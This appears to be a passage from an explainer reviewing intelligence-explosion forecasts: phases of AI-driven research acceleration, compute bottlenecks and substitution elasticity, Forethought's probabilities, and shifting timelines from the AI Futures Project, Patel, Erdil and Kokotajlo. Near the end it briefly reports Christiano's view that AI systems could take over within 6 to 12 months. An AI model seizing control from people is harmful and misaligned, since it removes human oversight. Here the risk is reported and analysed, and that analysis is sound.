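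In Burtsev's model, fast progress is poor evidence that AI improvement has become self-sustaining. A company can improve its models quickly just by buying chips and hiring people, while improvement that has only just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress. Because companies also learn from one another, improvement can be self-sustaining across the industry even if it isn't at any single company, so measurements at one company could miss it.

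### The likely phases

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, AI improves at a steady percentage rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each new generation takes less time to develop and the growth rate climbs. Eventually that time can't fall any further, and AI improves at a new, much higher steady rate. Finally, the easy improvements run out and progress levels off.

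The growth rate rises only in the second phase. How much it rises depends on how far companies can cut the generation time, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute for training doubling roughly every day, but it doubts that progress will get that fast.

The new steady rate could still be alarming. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would bring ten years of AI progress at the earlier pace. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for training runs and reinforcement learning.

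Ord also warns that the usual measures could be misleading in an intelligence explosion. A model that never made a mistake on the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite time horizon by METR's measure, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with new ideas.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of computing power

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. People disagree about how much this would slow them down.

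The answer depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. Forethought's forecast assumes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally good ones that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking. If thinking and computing are equally important to research, and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by this much, ignoring crowding:

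| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 900 times as much thinking |
|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 240 times |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 30 times |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would at most double the speed of research. The argument therefore depends on the elasticity more than on almost anything else, and the evidence for its value is weak.

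Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a company can afford ten large experiments a year and then doubles its software's efficiency. It could now run twenty experiments of the old size. But it also uses the better software to train a more powerful model, and if experiments have to grow with that model, it can still run only ten.

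The problem mostly disappears if small experiments are informative enough, and AI might get better at extrapolating from them. But some ideas are useful only at a large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little.

Human AI researchers don't seem to think they depend heavily on computing power. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, which Forethought cites, they guessed that having a tenth as much computing power would slow them down by 40%. If computing power mattered as much as Forethought assumes, the slowdown would be 68%. But their guess was for a tenfold cut, and a company with millions of automated researchers would have far less computing power per researcher than that.

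*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes another way around the shortage. It forecasts that an intelligence explosion would come mainly from better *research taste*, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, so it can speed up progress without extra chips. Faster coding helps less and less, because a company can soon write code for more experiments than it has computing power to run.

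Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times better before it ended. Forethought expects at least several tenfold improvements. AI companies used to increase effective compute about tenfold a year through better chips and software combined, so on Erdil and Barnett's view the explosion would add roughly one year of progress at that pace.

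A shortage of chips would not rule out an explosion if AI also improved chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies software and hardware together. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that an explosion could happen even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation advances quickly enough in both fields. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard. An explosion that needed new hardware would have to wait for factories, so it would probably begin over years rather than months.

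### Forecasts of how much progress will speed up

Forethought gives a 60% chance that, once AI has taken over all AI research, more than three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten will. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months or less are 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when better chips and software both contributed. The forecast assumes that no one deliberately slows down and that companies get no more chips.

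The 60% depends more on the jump at the start than on the feedback loop. Forethought's central guess is that full automation will immediately make software progress eight times as fast. Because it assumes that software used to account for half of all progress, a year at that speed would bring four years' worth, even if the pace never rose again. With its central values for the other numbers, the pace would hardly rise, because each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the one before.

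Forethought chose the eightfold figure, which is lower than its survey and a simple economic model suggested, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements. Five AI researchers whom its team surveyed gave answers that imply a jump of about 10 times when they estimated the whole effect at once, and 28 times when they estimated its parts separately. The economic model gave 15 times.

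To fit ten years of progress into one, software would have to improve 20 times as fast as it used to, on average over the year. That requires a much bigger jump, or a loop that keeps accelerating for a long time. Forethought thinks fitting 30 years into one would take either enormous room for improvement or a completely new approach to AI.

These forecasts cover what would happen after full automation. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when automation will come, and it has revised its dates repeatedly. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation of coding, and a 60% chance within three years. By April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029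 to mid-2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. A company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up such an AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

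Forecasts that move by years within months deserve limited trust, but the latest change has a better basis than the one in December. The December delay came largely from the group revising its model to assume that AI would speed up research less before full automation. METR has since estimated this speedup at Anthropic, and its figure is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The estimate covers only one company, but it is a measurement of something the group had previously assumed.

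The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast at about the same time. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

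According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once argued that AI would take off slowly, also predicts very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until they have much better security and alignment.

These forecasts are not independent. Patel's essay and the AI Futures Project's update both rely on METR's report, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped Patel with the research and writing. If METR has overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, several of the shortest forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

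Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both consider this a fairly small disagreement and think that even a 20% chance means the world needs a plan.

Their views of the most likely outcome are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
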